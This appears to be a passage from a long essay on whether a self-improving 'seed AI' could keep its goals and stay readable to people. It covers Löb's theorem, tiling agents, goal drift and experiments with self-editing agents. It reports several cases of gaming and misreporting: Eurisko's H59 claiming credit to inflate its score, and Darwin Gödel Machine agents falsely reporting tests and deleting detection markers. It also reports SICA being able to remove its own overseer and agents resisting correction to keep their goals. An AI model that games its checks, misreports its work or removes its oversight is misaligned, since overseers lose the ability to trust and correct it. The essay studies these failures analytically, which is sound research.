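Whether an optimised program stays readable probably depends a great deal on the language in which the search takes place. A programmer can usually understand a small change to a Python program, but may not be able to tell what a change to one of Thompson's 1,800 bits does without measuring the chip. A readable language can also help the search itself. Mankowitz and Michi reported that working with processor instructions becomes limiting as an algorithm grows, and that they were exploring searches directly in languages such as C++. One premise of the original argument is that a program writing for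 its own use gains little from the features that make code readable to people. But if large programs are easier to improve when a line of code can express a whole idea, a seed AI would have had reason to keep at least some of those features.

Size is the biggest obstacle to drawing conclusions about a seed AI, because the optimised components are all tiny compared with a generally intelligent program. The difficulty of understanding a program can also grow much faster than its length. Four parts can interact in six pairs, 32 parts in 496, and a million parts in about 500 billion. Human engineers avoid this problem by using modules. Thompson was not surprised that the evolved circuit had none, because the way the bits described a circuit did not favour modules.

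Strange code causes much less trouble if it stays inside a component with a simple job. A programmer who calls AlphaDev's routine only needs to know that it sorts, which a test or a proof can establish. A large program could contain thousands of such routines, and people could still understand it as a whole. If an optimiser also rearranged the connections between them, as AlphaDev did on a very small scale with its missing check, people could no longer understand the program one component at a time.

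Designers can also make the search optimise for readability, although none of the results described here came from doing so. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve can use program length and complexity to keep a variety of candidates in its population. This may save some short, simple programs from early elimination, but it doesn't reward them for being clear. Novikov and colleagues offer a more direct method, in which a second language model grades each program for qualities such as simplicity and the search takes the grade into account. Such a grade could fail as other rewards for looking good do, by favouring programs that seem simple to the grader but that people can't follow.

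### Which of these a seed AI would have resembled

As long as a seed AI could make only blind changes to its own code, it would have resembled Thompson's search, though in software. But in 2001 Yudkowsky expected a mature AI to design its parts as an engineer does, rather than evolve them. If he was right, Thompson's circuit is a poor guide to what a mature seed AI would have produced. Nobody chose the connections between the circuit's cells for a reason, so there was none for people to discover afterwards. An AI that designed its components would have known its reasons and could have recorded them for people to read.

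According to Thompson's account of engineering, a person designing the evolved circuit on paper would have to work with equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it at once. Because this is impractical, engineers accept restrictions that keep a design simple enough to think about. An AI that could keep track of far more would need fewer restrictions, and might deliberately design something as tangled as Thompson's circuit. It could give a reason for every connection, but the full explanation might be too long for any person to follow.

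That reply probably goes too far, because a more capable designer would also attempt larger designs. A program meant to make an AI more intelligent would soon strain the AI's ability to keep track of it, however great that ability was, so a mature seed AI would probably still have had modules. But each module might have been as large as the AI could manage, which could be far too large for its programmers to follow.

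AlphaEvolve may resemble a seed AI more closely than the earlier systems do, since it makes purposeful changes to source code and tests them. But the language model that proposes the changes is a neural network that people can't read, and it writes in a readable style because it learned from human code. The AI that Yudkowsky planned in 2001 would have started without such a library. It would have learned to program from its designers and the code they had written by hand for it, and nobody knows how long it would have kept writing as they did. It would also have been harder to keep transparent, because its designers would have had to understand the part that writes the programs, which the AI would have been trying hardest to improve. The AlphaEvolve team needs to understand only the programs that come out.

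## Can goals be shown to survive rewriting without reading the result?

If a seed AI's successors became too complicated for people to follow, its programmers would need another way to know that its goals had survived. The main proposal was a mathematical proof, which people could check without understanding the program. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, takes his model from chip design. A company can't patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers prove beforehand that the design is correct.

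Engineers can verify a chip design without checking every transistor by eye. An engineer chooses each intermediate result, a complex program finds a formal proof of it, and a simple program verifies each step. A person reading ten billion steps would miss a mistake, and a theorem-proving program working alone would face an exponentially growing number of possibilities. Yudkowsky suggested that a true AI might combine the engineer's inventiveness with the verifier's reliability and so keep its goals through a great many rewrites.

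Engineers can prove that a chip multiplies because they choose designs they understand, and this understanding tells them which intermediate results to try. The analogy with a seed AI is limited because the version writing the successor would have to supply that understanding. The proof would spare people from reading the successor, but only because another program had in effect analyzed it for them.

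Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, wanted such a proof to cover only what the AI is trying to do, not whether its plans succeed. An AI whose plan fails can revise its model of the world and try again, but it may not get a second chance after a rewrite that corrupts its goals.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already published a design for the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after a proof justifies the change. One part of the program deals with the outside world while another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's entire initial program, whatever is known about its environment, and its utility function, which is the expected reward over the rest of its lifetime. The machine may rewrite any part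 of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, but it must first prove that making the change now will bring more expected reward than continuing to search.

Suppose such a machine earns one point for each game of Nim it wins, and its current program wins 1,000 games an hour. A table of good moves would double that rate but take six minutes to build. With an hour left, building the table leaves 54 minutes of faster play and earns 1,800 points instead of 1,000, so the change is worth making if the search finds nothing better. With ten minutes left, building the table earns about 133 points instead of 167, so the machine should keep its current program.

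The option to keep searching includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so Schmidhuber could show that any change the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and utility function. None of this involves human readers, and the machine would give up readable code as soon as it could prove that doing so would increase its utility.

Like any system that demands proofs, a Gödel machine rejects good changes that it can't prove are good, and in a complicated environment that could be nearly all of them. Yudkowsky and Salamon's paper lists Gödel machines among the "theoretical toy systems" that researchers might extend to more realistic conditions. A deeper difficulty arises when the new program will also rewrite itself based on proofs, because the old program then has to rely on proofs it hasn't checked.

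### Löb's theorem

Let T be a proof system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The logician Martin Löb proved the following theorem in 1955:

> If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", and add "P is false" to T's axioms. The enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove P. It thereby proves its own consistency, since adding "P is false" causes a contradiction only if T proves P. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must then be inconsistent, so T proves P.

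It follows that a consistent T can't prove that everything it proves is true. If it could, it would prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1.

Suppose an AI called A takes an action only if the proof system T proves that the action is safe. A is considering building a cleverer successor, B, that follows the same rule and also uses T.

1. A can't list everything B will do, because B will think of things that A can't. A therefore needs a general argument about B.
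2. By examining B's design, A can prove that B will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
3. To approve B, A has to conclude that any action B takes really is safe.
4. This requires A to prove, for each action B might take, "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves such a statement only if it also proves outright that the action is safe.
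6. A can therefore approve B only by establishing in advance that each of B's possible actions is safe, which defeats the purpose of building something cleverer.

This is called the Löbian obstacle. It gives no reason to think B is dangerous. A mathematician who trusts T would also trust B, but only by assuming that T is reliable, which T itself can't prove.

A could use a stronger system than its successor's. Let T₁ consist of T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same kind of axiom about T₁, and so on. An AI using T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. The tenth successor uses T itself and can't approve another that uses T. Each version could also prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of what a self-improving program needs.

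### Agents that can approve their own kind

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) is the fullest early treatment of the problem. An agent design "tiles" if an agent of that design will approve a successor of the same design, so the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor. The paper describes several formal constructions in which the sequence of successors can continue indefinitely, so Löb's theorem doesn't make tiling impossible.

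Fallenstein devised one of these constructions, in which the proof system refers to a number without specifying it. If the number is greater than zero, an agent may trust what its successor proves, provided it reads the successor's statements as being about a number one smaller. Because the system never specifies a starting value, one can't point to a generation at which the trust ends. But the agent then trusts its successor only under a rather strange condition. The constructions also concern agents that act on what they can prove with certainty, whereas a real AI would have to choose a successor using uncertain beliefs about the world.

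*Vingean Reflection* (2015), by Fallenstein and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, sets out the more general problem of how to reason about a mind cleverer than one's own in general terms, without working through its decisions one by one. They named it after the writer Vernor Vinge, who observed that one can't predict exactly what such a mind will do.

An agent can also go wrong by trusting its successors too readily. Suppose an agent has to make sure that a button eventually gets pressed. On Monday it considers leaving the job to Tuesday's version. That version will have the same goal and will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that the button will get pressed and does nothing. Tuesday's version reasons the same way, and so does every later one. Each has "proved" that the button will get pressed, but it never does. This problem, called the procrastination paradox,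 rules out the simplest response to the Löbian obstacle, which would be to add an axiom that the agent's own system can be trusted.

Fallenstein and Soares had partial solutions to both difficulties in simplified settings. They had not worked out how an agent should trust a successor while uncertain about mathematics itself, as any agent with limited time must be. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI made progress on this with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. A logical inductor comes to trust the probabilities it will assign later. It avoids Löb's theorem because this trust falls short of certainty that its later judgements are right. But the method needs far more computing than is practical. It also addresses only what a reasoner should believe, and leaves open when an agent should hand control to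 a successor.

### Which agents would keep their goals

Whether an AI can prove that a successor shares its goals is a separate question from whether it wants the successor to share them. Yudkowsky and Omohundro had argued informally that it would want this. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) showed under some standard assumptions that agents able to change their utility functions won't choose to. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), specifies that the agent in this result changes itself only if it expects a strict improvement. An agent that made any change it expected to be no worse could still go wrong.

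Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, removed that condition and showed how much the survival of an agent's goals depends on the way it evaluates its future. In their example, an AI plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the highest possible score.

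In their model, an agent scores each moment between 0 and 1 and gives later moments less weight. If each moment counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, the highest possible total is 10. Suppose the AI expects a total of 6 from playing properly. After the change it would no longer care which moves it made, and by its original standards it would score only 2. Three kinds of agent would judge the change differently:

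| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of playing on | Value of the change | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | by the utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 | makes the change |
| Ignorant | by its present utility function, assuming it will go on acting as it does now | 6 | 6 | may do either |
| Realistic | by its present utility function, taking into account how the change would affect its actions | 6 | 2 | refuses |

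Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal way of choosing actions, every version it turns into will also act optimally by the original utility function. They concede that it is "nearly tautological" for a realistic agent to perform well, since it evaluates actions by that standard. The result is still useful because it identifies two ordinary-looking designs that fail. Someone who had never considered self-modification could easily build one of them, the ignorant agent.

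The theorem allows the agent to make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code, and it doesn't require anyone to read the result. In that respect it is what the original argument needs. But it covers only the situations the agent actually reaches, and a later version might behave badly in others. It also doesn't cover an agent that leaves its utility function alone and tampers with the chess program to make it report a win.

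Like Yudkowsky's AI with three top-level goals, a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. If it is supposed to learn its goals gradually from people, it may prefer to rewrite itself to keep its current goals and stop learning.

### Agents that make mistakes

Everitt and colleagues assume an agent that always picks the best action. One might expect an agent that is nearly perfect to be nearly as safe, but Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, found that this can be false. They considered an agent that may choose an action worth slightly less than the best one, with the shortfall never exceeding ε. If γ is the weight of each moment relative to the one before, the value such an agent could lose from step t onwards is at most about

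> ε / γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1 / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the most an agent can gain from any point onwards is 100. If ε is 0.01, the possible loss grows as follows:

| Step | Possible loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.03 |
| 501 | 1.5 |
| 918 | 100 |

The growth comes from how the agent discounts the future. A total disaster that begins at step 918 has a present value of just under 0.01, because 100 × 0.99⁹¹⁷ is about 0.0099. An agent that tolerates errors of up to 0.01 may therefore accept a rewrite that ruins everything from that step on. Unlike a build-up of many small independent risks, a single rewrite that looks almost harmless can do all the damage.

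If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function or its beliefs about the environment are slightly wrong, the possible loss doesn't grow with time, because the agent won't make changes it judges to be bad. The loss can still be large from the beginning. With the same values of γ and ε, the formula for inaccurate beliefs gives a possible loss of 99.5 out of 100.

These figures describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody can correct it. But a proof of goal preservation is supposed to cover the worst case. A seed AI, particularly a young one, would often have failed to choose the best action, so Everitt and colleagues' theorem wouldn't have applied to it.

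### Goals about a world that turns out to be different

So far, the utility function has meant the same thing to every version of the agent, which is a strong assumption about a program that keeps improving its understanding of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc, who worked with the Singularity Institute, examined what happens when this assumption fails. An ontology is an agent's model of what things exist and what states they can be in. If the agent's goal refers to things in one ontology and the agent adopts another, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning.

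Suppose a robot believes a corridor has four positions and wants to be at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five. The ends of the old corridor plainly correspond to the ends of the new one, so the robot still knows where to go. But if it had wanted the second position from the left, it would have to decide whether that now means the second position, the third, or something in between.

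De Blanc proposed translating between the two models in the way that best preserves the effects of the agent's actions. In the corridor, moving left or right should have similar results in both models. The agent then scores each state in the new model by translating it into the old one and applying its original utility function. If a new state corresponds partly to one old state and partly to another, its score is a weighted average of theirs.

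This is a sensible way to translate between corridors, but it is much less clear that it would find the right translation for a goal about people's welfare if the AI replaced its ideas of "person" and "welfare" with concepts from a science nobody had yet invented. Two translations might predict the effects of actions equally well but imply different things about what is good. Hibbard proposes that designers describe a goal and the AI find the structures in its learned model that fit the description. The description stays the same as the model changes, but the goal survives only if the AI keeps matching the description to the right structures.

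The AI could prove that its successor will maximise the translated utility function, but proving that the translation is faithful would require a definition of "faithful", which is what is in dispute. Humans also couldn't judge the translation themselves if they couldn't read the new ontology.

### Goals that settle down

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel instead wants an AI to improve its goals as it learns. In 2020 he considered an AI whose goal was both to bring about some benefit and to replace this goal with a better one in the same spirit, which it would then fulfil. Each new goal would contain the same instruction to replace itself, giving a sequence of goals G, G₁, G₂ and so on. Goertzel wondered whether the sequence would converge, so that after enough improvements each goal would be almost the same as the next.

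He sketched a way to measure the distance between such self-referring goals and thought it plausible that they would converge. He compared this to the Koch snowflake, a shape made by repeatedly adding smaller triangles to the sides of a larger one. The first few versions look quite different, but the hundredth and the hundred-and-first are practically identical.

Even if the sketch is right, it gives little reason to expect the seed's original goals to survive. Suppose the first improvement moves the goal by one unit and each later one moves it half as far as the one before. The total movement is two units, and seven-eighths of it happens in the first three steps. Goertzel likewise concluded that a very advanced AI might have reason to expect its goals to stay roughly the same, but he knew of no reason to expect this of an AI starting with goals like ours.

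A goal can also drift without limit even if each step is smaller than the last. If it moves by one unit, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total passes 14 units within a million steps and keeps growing. A late version that compared itself only with its own successor would see nothing wrong.

In a 2024 paper on "metagoals", Goertzel proposed giving the AI higher-level goals that keep its other goals stable or at least limit how fast they change. He drew partly on the contraction mapping theorem. A contraction is a rule that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. According to the theorem, applying the rule repeatedly leads to a single point that the rule leaves unchanged. If an AI's way of revising its goals were a contraction, its goals would converge on a fixed set.

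However, if each revision halves the distance between any two sets of goals, an AI that began with kind goals and one that began with cruel ones would end up with the same goals. This would be excellent if the revision rule led to good goals, and would make it more important to inspect the rule than the seed's initial goals. But it isn't preservation in the sense the original argument requires. To preserve the difference between good and bad seeds, the rule would have to be a contraction only within a limited region around the good goals, and someone would have to show that the seed began inside that region.

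### Rewriting and the ability to learn

A seed AI whose goals were still open to correction would need to learn reliably from a limited number of examples. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when an agent that modifies itself can still do this.

Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and may raise the polynomial's degree when that seems useful. A polynomial of degree nine can reproduce any pattern of labels on ten points, even a random one, so a perfect fit to ten examples would be no evidence about the eleventh. The VC dimension of a set of rules, a measure of its capacity, is the largest number of points the set can label in every possible way. An agent that keeps raising the degree to improve its fit may end up unable to learn something it could have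 learned at the start. They call this conflict the "utility-learning tension".

There is a proof that an agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if there is a finite limit on the capacity of all the rules it could ever reach, taken together. Limiting the capacity at each step isn't enough. An agent that holds only one rule at a time has almost no capacity at any moment, but it can still fit anything if it can move through endlessly many rules in response to the data.

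Their remedy is to accept a modification only if it improves performance on separate test data by a fixed margin beyond what chance could explain, and keeps the agent within a set of rules whose capacity was limited in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least that margin, which limits the number of changes. If the error rate starts at 30 per cent, the best possible is 10 per cent and the margin is 1 percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 changes, which is far closer to Christiano's tens than to a billion.

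Applying the performance test doesn't require reading the modified program, although someone has to establish the limit on capacity. But the agent might be able to improve its score by weakening the requirements. Wang and colleagues say the mechanism that enforces these requirements must be unchangeable, under outside control, or subject to a further check whenever the agent modifies it. They recognise that the further check would also need protection, and they don't claim to have solved this regress. The difficulty resembles the Löbian obstacle, though it arises for a different reason.

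*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to human control. Feedback from people is a finite set of examples, so if an agent's capacity grows without limit, it could satisfy every correction it has received without learning the general lesson. This would undermine Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that treats its programmers' corrections as information about what its goals should be, because even an AI willing to learn from them might have rewritten itself in a way that left it unable to.

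However, the theorem shows only when a guarantee is lost, not that learning will fail. Large neural networks often learn well with far more capacity than guarantees of this kind allow. Wang and colleagues also assume that the examples come from an unchanging source, and they mostly consider one kind of modification at a time. A seed AI would have changed many parts of itself together and, once powerful, would have changed the world its examples came from.

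### What a proof would need from the seed

The parallel with mathematical induction already required people to check the seed's goals and its rule for approving successors. Under the formal results, people would also have to know that the seed evaluates the future like a realistic agent, and that its optimisation errors are small enough or guarded against in some other way. They would have to examine how it translates goals into a new ontology, and they would need a sound proof checker and reason to believe the axioms.

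Some of this is manageable. A proof checker can be small enough for people to read in full, and the axioms describing a processor can come from its makers. Nobody knows what the rule for approving successors should be, but it might also be short.

Even the axioms about hardware can be false. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the "rowhammer" attack as an example. Someone might prove from a computer's circuit diagram that a program can't alter a certain memory cell. But by changing the neighbouring cells very rapidly, the program can disturb the protected cell electrically and alter it without writing to it. The page concludes that a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, since any such proof could be wrong about the real world.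 In 2010 Yudkowsky had hoped to avoid this problem by proving what an AI was trying to do instead of what would happen. Rowhammer affects that plan too, because an AI's goals are stored in memory.

The seed's goals are the hardest thing to check, because they are likely to depend on concepts it has learned. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that building AI that provably meets human requirements is the only path to guaranteed safety. Tegmark and Omohundro expect to do this with formal verification and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Their version of the proof proposal thus includes inspection from the start, though they expect advanced AI to do much of the work.

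In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent systems will be better at turning what they know into ordinary code. If he is right, greater intelligence could make a system's knowledge easier to extract, contrary to the argument that transparency would have been temporary. The AI would supply each program with a proof that it meets its specification, much as in proof-carrying code. But a person would still have to write the specification, and nobody knows how to do that for general intelligence.

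Instead of specifying a seed AI's goals by hand, its designers might have tried letting it learn what they meant and then proving that later versions kept the same goals. They would then have needed a version that already had workable concepts of people and harm but that they could still read, and no theorem guarantees that such a version would have existed.

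## What systems that edit their own code have done

The closest things to a seed AI that researchers have built are programs that edit parts of their own code. For each one, we can check whether people could still read the code afterwards and whether the features its designers cared about survived. All of them are far simpler than the AI Yudkowsky planned. The more capable ones get most of their ability from a neural network, which nobody could read even before the editing began.

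### Eurisko

Lenat started work on Eurisko in 1976, after the limits of an earlier program, AM, had become clear. AM looked for interesting mathematical ideas by making small changes to definitions written in the programming language LISP. According to the journalist George Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), AM did well for its first 200 or so discoveries, but then the share of its ideas that were good fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent. Lenat had written AM's heuristics, or rules of thumb, for set theory, and they worked less well on the arithmetic AM later discovered. He wanted a program that could revise its heuristics as well as its definitions.

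According to Lenat's own account, *EURISKO* (1983), the Eurisko program stored each concept as a list of labelled entries called slots. It stored its rules, called heuristics, the same way, so a rule for changing concepts could also change rules. Each concept and rule had a number from 0 to 1,000, called "Worth", that recorded how useful it had been.

One of Eurisko's heuristics was to generalise any rule that had often succeeded. Eurisko applied it to a rule called H12 and made a copy that replaced an AND between two conditions with an OR. The copy seemed relevant more often than H12 but was never useful more often, so Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko then wrote several new rules that would have prevented the mistake, tried them, and kept a rule against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

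Readable structure helped Eurisko improve. At first, each heuristic consisted mainly of two blocks of LISP, one for when to apply it and one for what to do, and some blocks ran to more than a page. When Eurisko changed these blocks, it almost always produced useless rules. Lenat gradually divided them among many slots, each for a particular kind of test or action, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three. A much larger share of Eurisko's changes then produced useful rules, because it was altering short pieces of code with a known purpose.

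Splitting the code into small, labelled pieces helped both Lenat and Eurisko, which is further evidence that a self-improving program can benefit from readable code. But Eurisko needed this structure because it understood very little of the code it was changing, and a mature seed AI might have needed it less.

Readable rules could still be hard to understand. A Eurisko rule called H59 quickly reached a Worth of 999, nearly the maximum, and Lenat couldn't see what was so good about it until he watched it run. Whenever Eurisko produced a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers and so received some of the credit.

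Lenat had meant Worth to measure usefulness, but H59 broke that connection. He found this kind of cheating very hard to prevent, because the rules could alter any safeguard he added to the code. Eventually he set aside a small core of code that the rest of Eurisko couldn't modify. Yudkowsky later argued that a mature AI would defeat protections its goals didn't support, but Eurisko was much too weak to test this. It also had no goal system that could have given it a reason to reject H59.

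Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and Eurisko should delete them. By luck, it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted. Eurisko also made a harmless change that went against Lenat's design. He had deliberately made no distinction between ordinary rules and rules about rules, but Eurisko introduced one and kept it after finding that rules took much longer to run on other rules.

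Eurisko was least successful at changing the code that controlled it. Lenat had made the main loop editable so that Eurisko could improve it, but every change Eurisko made there caused bugs. Eurisko did slightly better at changing its other functions. LISP has a fast test for whether two names refer to the same object in memory, and a slower test for whether two objects have the same contents. Eurisko replaced the slower test with the faster one in parts of its own code, which occasionally helped but usually introduced a bug.

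Lenat's involvement makes it hard to say what Eurisko would have become by itself. Its best-known success was designing fleets for the war game Traveller that won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Over roughly 1,300 hours of computing, Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours, which implies around 100 reviews. He removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded "those he understood and liked". He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the victory. Eurisko's rules may therefore have stayed readable partly because Lenat selected the ones he could understand.

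For a long time, people had to rely largely on Lenat's descriptions of AM and Eurisko. White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how a search of a public archive of old Stanford files turned up the code for both programs. seveno4's repository *EURISKO* explains how to run Eurisko on a modern computer, so others can now check how much the program did without Lenat.

### AERA

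AERA is closer to the original idea of a seed. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes it as starting from a small amount of hand-written code, also called a seed, and building the rest from experience.

Most of what AERA adds to its own code is "models", small rules that connect two patterns. One model might connect the command to grab a cube with the cube being attached to the hand. When AERA observes the command, it predicts the attachment. When the attachment is a goal, AERA makes the command a subgoal. It writes new models after it achieves a goal unexpectedly or a prediction fails, and deletes models that prove unreliable.

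Nivel and colleagues say the design must be "semantically transparent", by which they mean transparent to AERA itself, since it has to analyse its own structure in order to rewrite it. People benefit as well, because every model is small and uses the same notation, and AERA records each time a model makes a prediction. But a skill comes from many models running together, and the system may hold a vast number of them, so someone could understand any one model without knowing what AERA would do next. Rorbeck, in a thesis at Reykjavik University, looked at whether AERA and a similar system, NARS, could explain their own behaviour, which would spare people some of the work of interpreting the models.

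AERA's goals stay intact because it can't rewrite the part of itself that manages its motivations. Nivel and colleagues excluded that part because AERA might otherwise overstep the limits its designers had set. The program that runs the models also stays fixed.

These goals are also unlikely to change meaning as AERA learns, because its designers define them by things it can observe. In one experiment, it had the goal of pleasing an interviewer, which the designers defined as the interviewer saying "thank you" or asking another question. That definition is easy to preserve, but it hardly captures what pleasing somebody means.

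In that experiment, AERA watched two of its developers, who appeared as figures in a virtual room. One asked the other to pick up coloured blocks and put them elsewhere, using a vocabulary of about a dozen words. After a few minutes, AERA could take either part without mistakes. It also learned that it could get a block moved by asking the other person. AERA learned an impressive amount from a small seed, but the task is far too simple to show whether a much larger AERA would stay understandable.

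Nivel and colleagues saw speed as a reason to give up some readability. If AERA often ran the same sequence of models, it could replace them with machine code that was faster but harder to change. People could keep the original models as a readable specification, provided they could check that the machine code did the same thing. AERA is still under development, according to OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA*.

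### Language models that edit the code around them

Since 2025, several groups have built agents that use a language model to rewrite their own code. Each agent consists of the model and the ordinary code around it, which gives the model instructions, lets it run commands and edit files, and processes its answers. The agents edit this code but do not change the model's weights.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built an agent called SICA that can edit all of its own Python code, including its instructions to the language models. In each round, the best version so far looks through the results of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and writes it. SICA then tests the new version on programming problems and scores it by this formula:

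> score = 0.5 × success + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

Success is a number from 0 to 1, and the formula caps cost and time at $10 and 300 seconds per problem. SICA also halves the score of an agent that runs out of time. Oddly, an agent that gave up immediately and spent nothing would score 0.5, about the same as one that solved every problem but spent $10 and nearly 300 seconds on each. The formula also gives no direct credit for readable code.

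SICA's success rate on 50 programming problems from real software projects rose from 17 to 53 per cent over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. Progress was uneven, and the rate was 47 per cent in round nine but only 27 per cent in round 13. At first SICA could change a file only by overwriting all of it, so it wrote tools for replacing selected parts. Later it wrote a tool that finds where a program defines a particular name. Human programmers use similar tools, and Robeyns and colleagues could easily say what each change was for.

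SICA's designers also gave it an overseer, a separate call to a language model that normally checks every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck or has wandered off its task. The overseer can send the agent a message or stop it. But SICA can also edit the overseer's code, so it could remove the overseer. Under the scoring formula, keeping the overseer would improve SICA's score only if it saved enough time or money, or helped to solve enough problems, to justify its cost.

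Robeyns and colleagues tested SICA on hard mathematics and science questions, where it improved very little. In many runs, the main agent passed the question to a language model that specialised in reasoning. Someone who read SICA's Python code would learn that the agent had done this, but not how the model reached its answer.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, keeps an archive of earlier versions and sometimes returns to a weaker one in case it leads to a better version. Its developers reported that its success rate on a similar set of programming problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. It uses tests to judge changes, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires proofs.

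It also provided a clear case of a lost safety feature. Its agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they had not run, and the developers asked the system to fix this. They measured the fault with a program that relied on certain markers in the agents' records. One version earned a perfect score by removing the markers without solving the problem. The developers noticed because they could trace what each version had changed. This is much like the case of H59 more than 40 years earlier. The code was readable enough for people to discover the trick, but that didn't stop the system from using it.

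Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, changed how the search chooses which agent to modify next. They found that an agent's own test results were a poor guide to how good its descendants would be, so they pooled the results of each agent and all its descendants:

| | Agent's own results | First descendant | Second descendant | Pooled success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 out of 10 | 3 out of 10 | 3 out of 10 | 40% |
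| Agent B | 4 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 | 60% |

In this invented example, the earlier systems would tend to favour A because A itself did better, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to favour B. In the experiments, the earlier systems' measures correlated with long-term improvement at only 0.27 to 0.44, compared with 0.63 and 0.78 for the pooled measure. The best agent found by the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7 per cent of the test problems, compared with 53.3 per cent for the Darwin Gödel Machine's and 50 per cent for SICA's.

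The finding concerns programming ability, not goals, but it suggests that examining an early version may be a poor way to judge a long series of rewrites. Wang, Piękos and colleagues also proved that perfect knowledge of how well an agent's descendants would do is enough to imitate a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that the designers can repeat every test under the same conditions and that only the final agent matters. A seed AI that did something irreversible during a test would break both assumptions.

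Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made more of the improvement process editable. The Darwin Gödel Machine had used a fixed procedure to decide what an agent should try to improve. A hyperagent puts the code that performs tasks and the code that proposes improvements into a single program, and it can rewrite both. The four systems differ as follows:

| System | What it can edit | What stays fixed besides the language model | How it chooses the next agent to modify |
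|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | all of the agent's code, including the overseer | the scoring formula | takes the best version so far |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's code | the procedure that suggests improvements | favours good performance but keeps exploring |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | the agent's code | the search procedure | favours agents whose descendants do well |
| Hyperagents | the code for doing tasks and for improving itself | the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of which agent to modify | favours good performance but keeps exploring |

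The hyperagents improved at programming, reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. They also gave themselves a lasting memory and a way of tracking their performance. After learning on paper reviews and robotics, they were better at producing agents to grade mathematics solutions, and nearly all of this benefit came from changes that had improved the code they use to make improvements. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiments in isolated environments under human oversight, and they don't claim to have shown that the improvement accelerates or could continue indefinitely.

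The memory and performance records could help people too. A language model reads its own code as text, much as a person does, so clear names and notes probably help it plan its next change. This gives such agents a reason to keep their code readable that Yudkowsky's AI, with its built-in sense for code, might not have had. But developers who can name the main edits don't necessarily understand the whole program, and the 15 rounds are far fewer than a seed AI might have needed.

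Most of the intelligence in these agents is still in the language model. Keeping the surrounding code tidy does little to reveal what the model's internal parts mean, as Wentworth's argument about learned concepts would suggest.

### Changes that leave the code alone

An agent's behaviour can also drift without any change to its code or its network. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined agents that update themselves through their language model, their memory, their tools or the way they organise their work. In one test, a programming agent at first refused nearly all requests to write harmful code, but after building up a memory of past tasks it refused only about half.

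In another case, a customer-service agent learned from its records that refunds tended to go with high ratings, and began offering refunds that customers had not asked for. Each note in its memory might have been accurate and easy to read. The problem was the language model's inference from those notes, so an inspector would have found nothing wrong in the agent's code and might have missed the problem when reading its memory as well.

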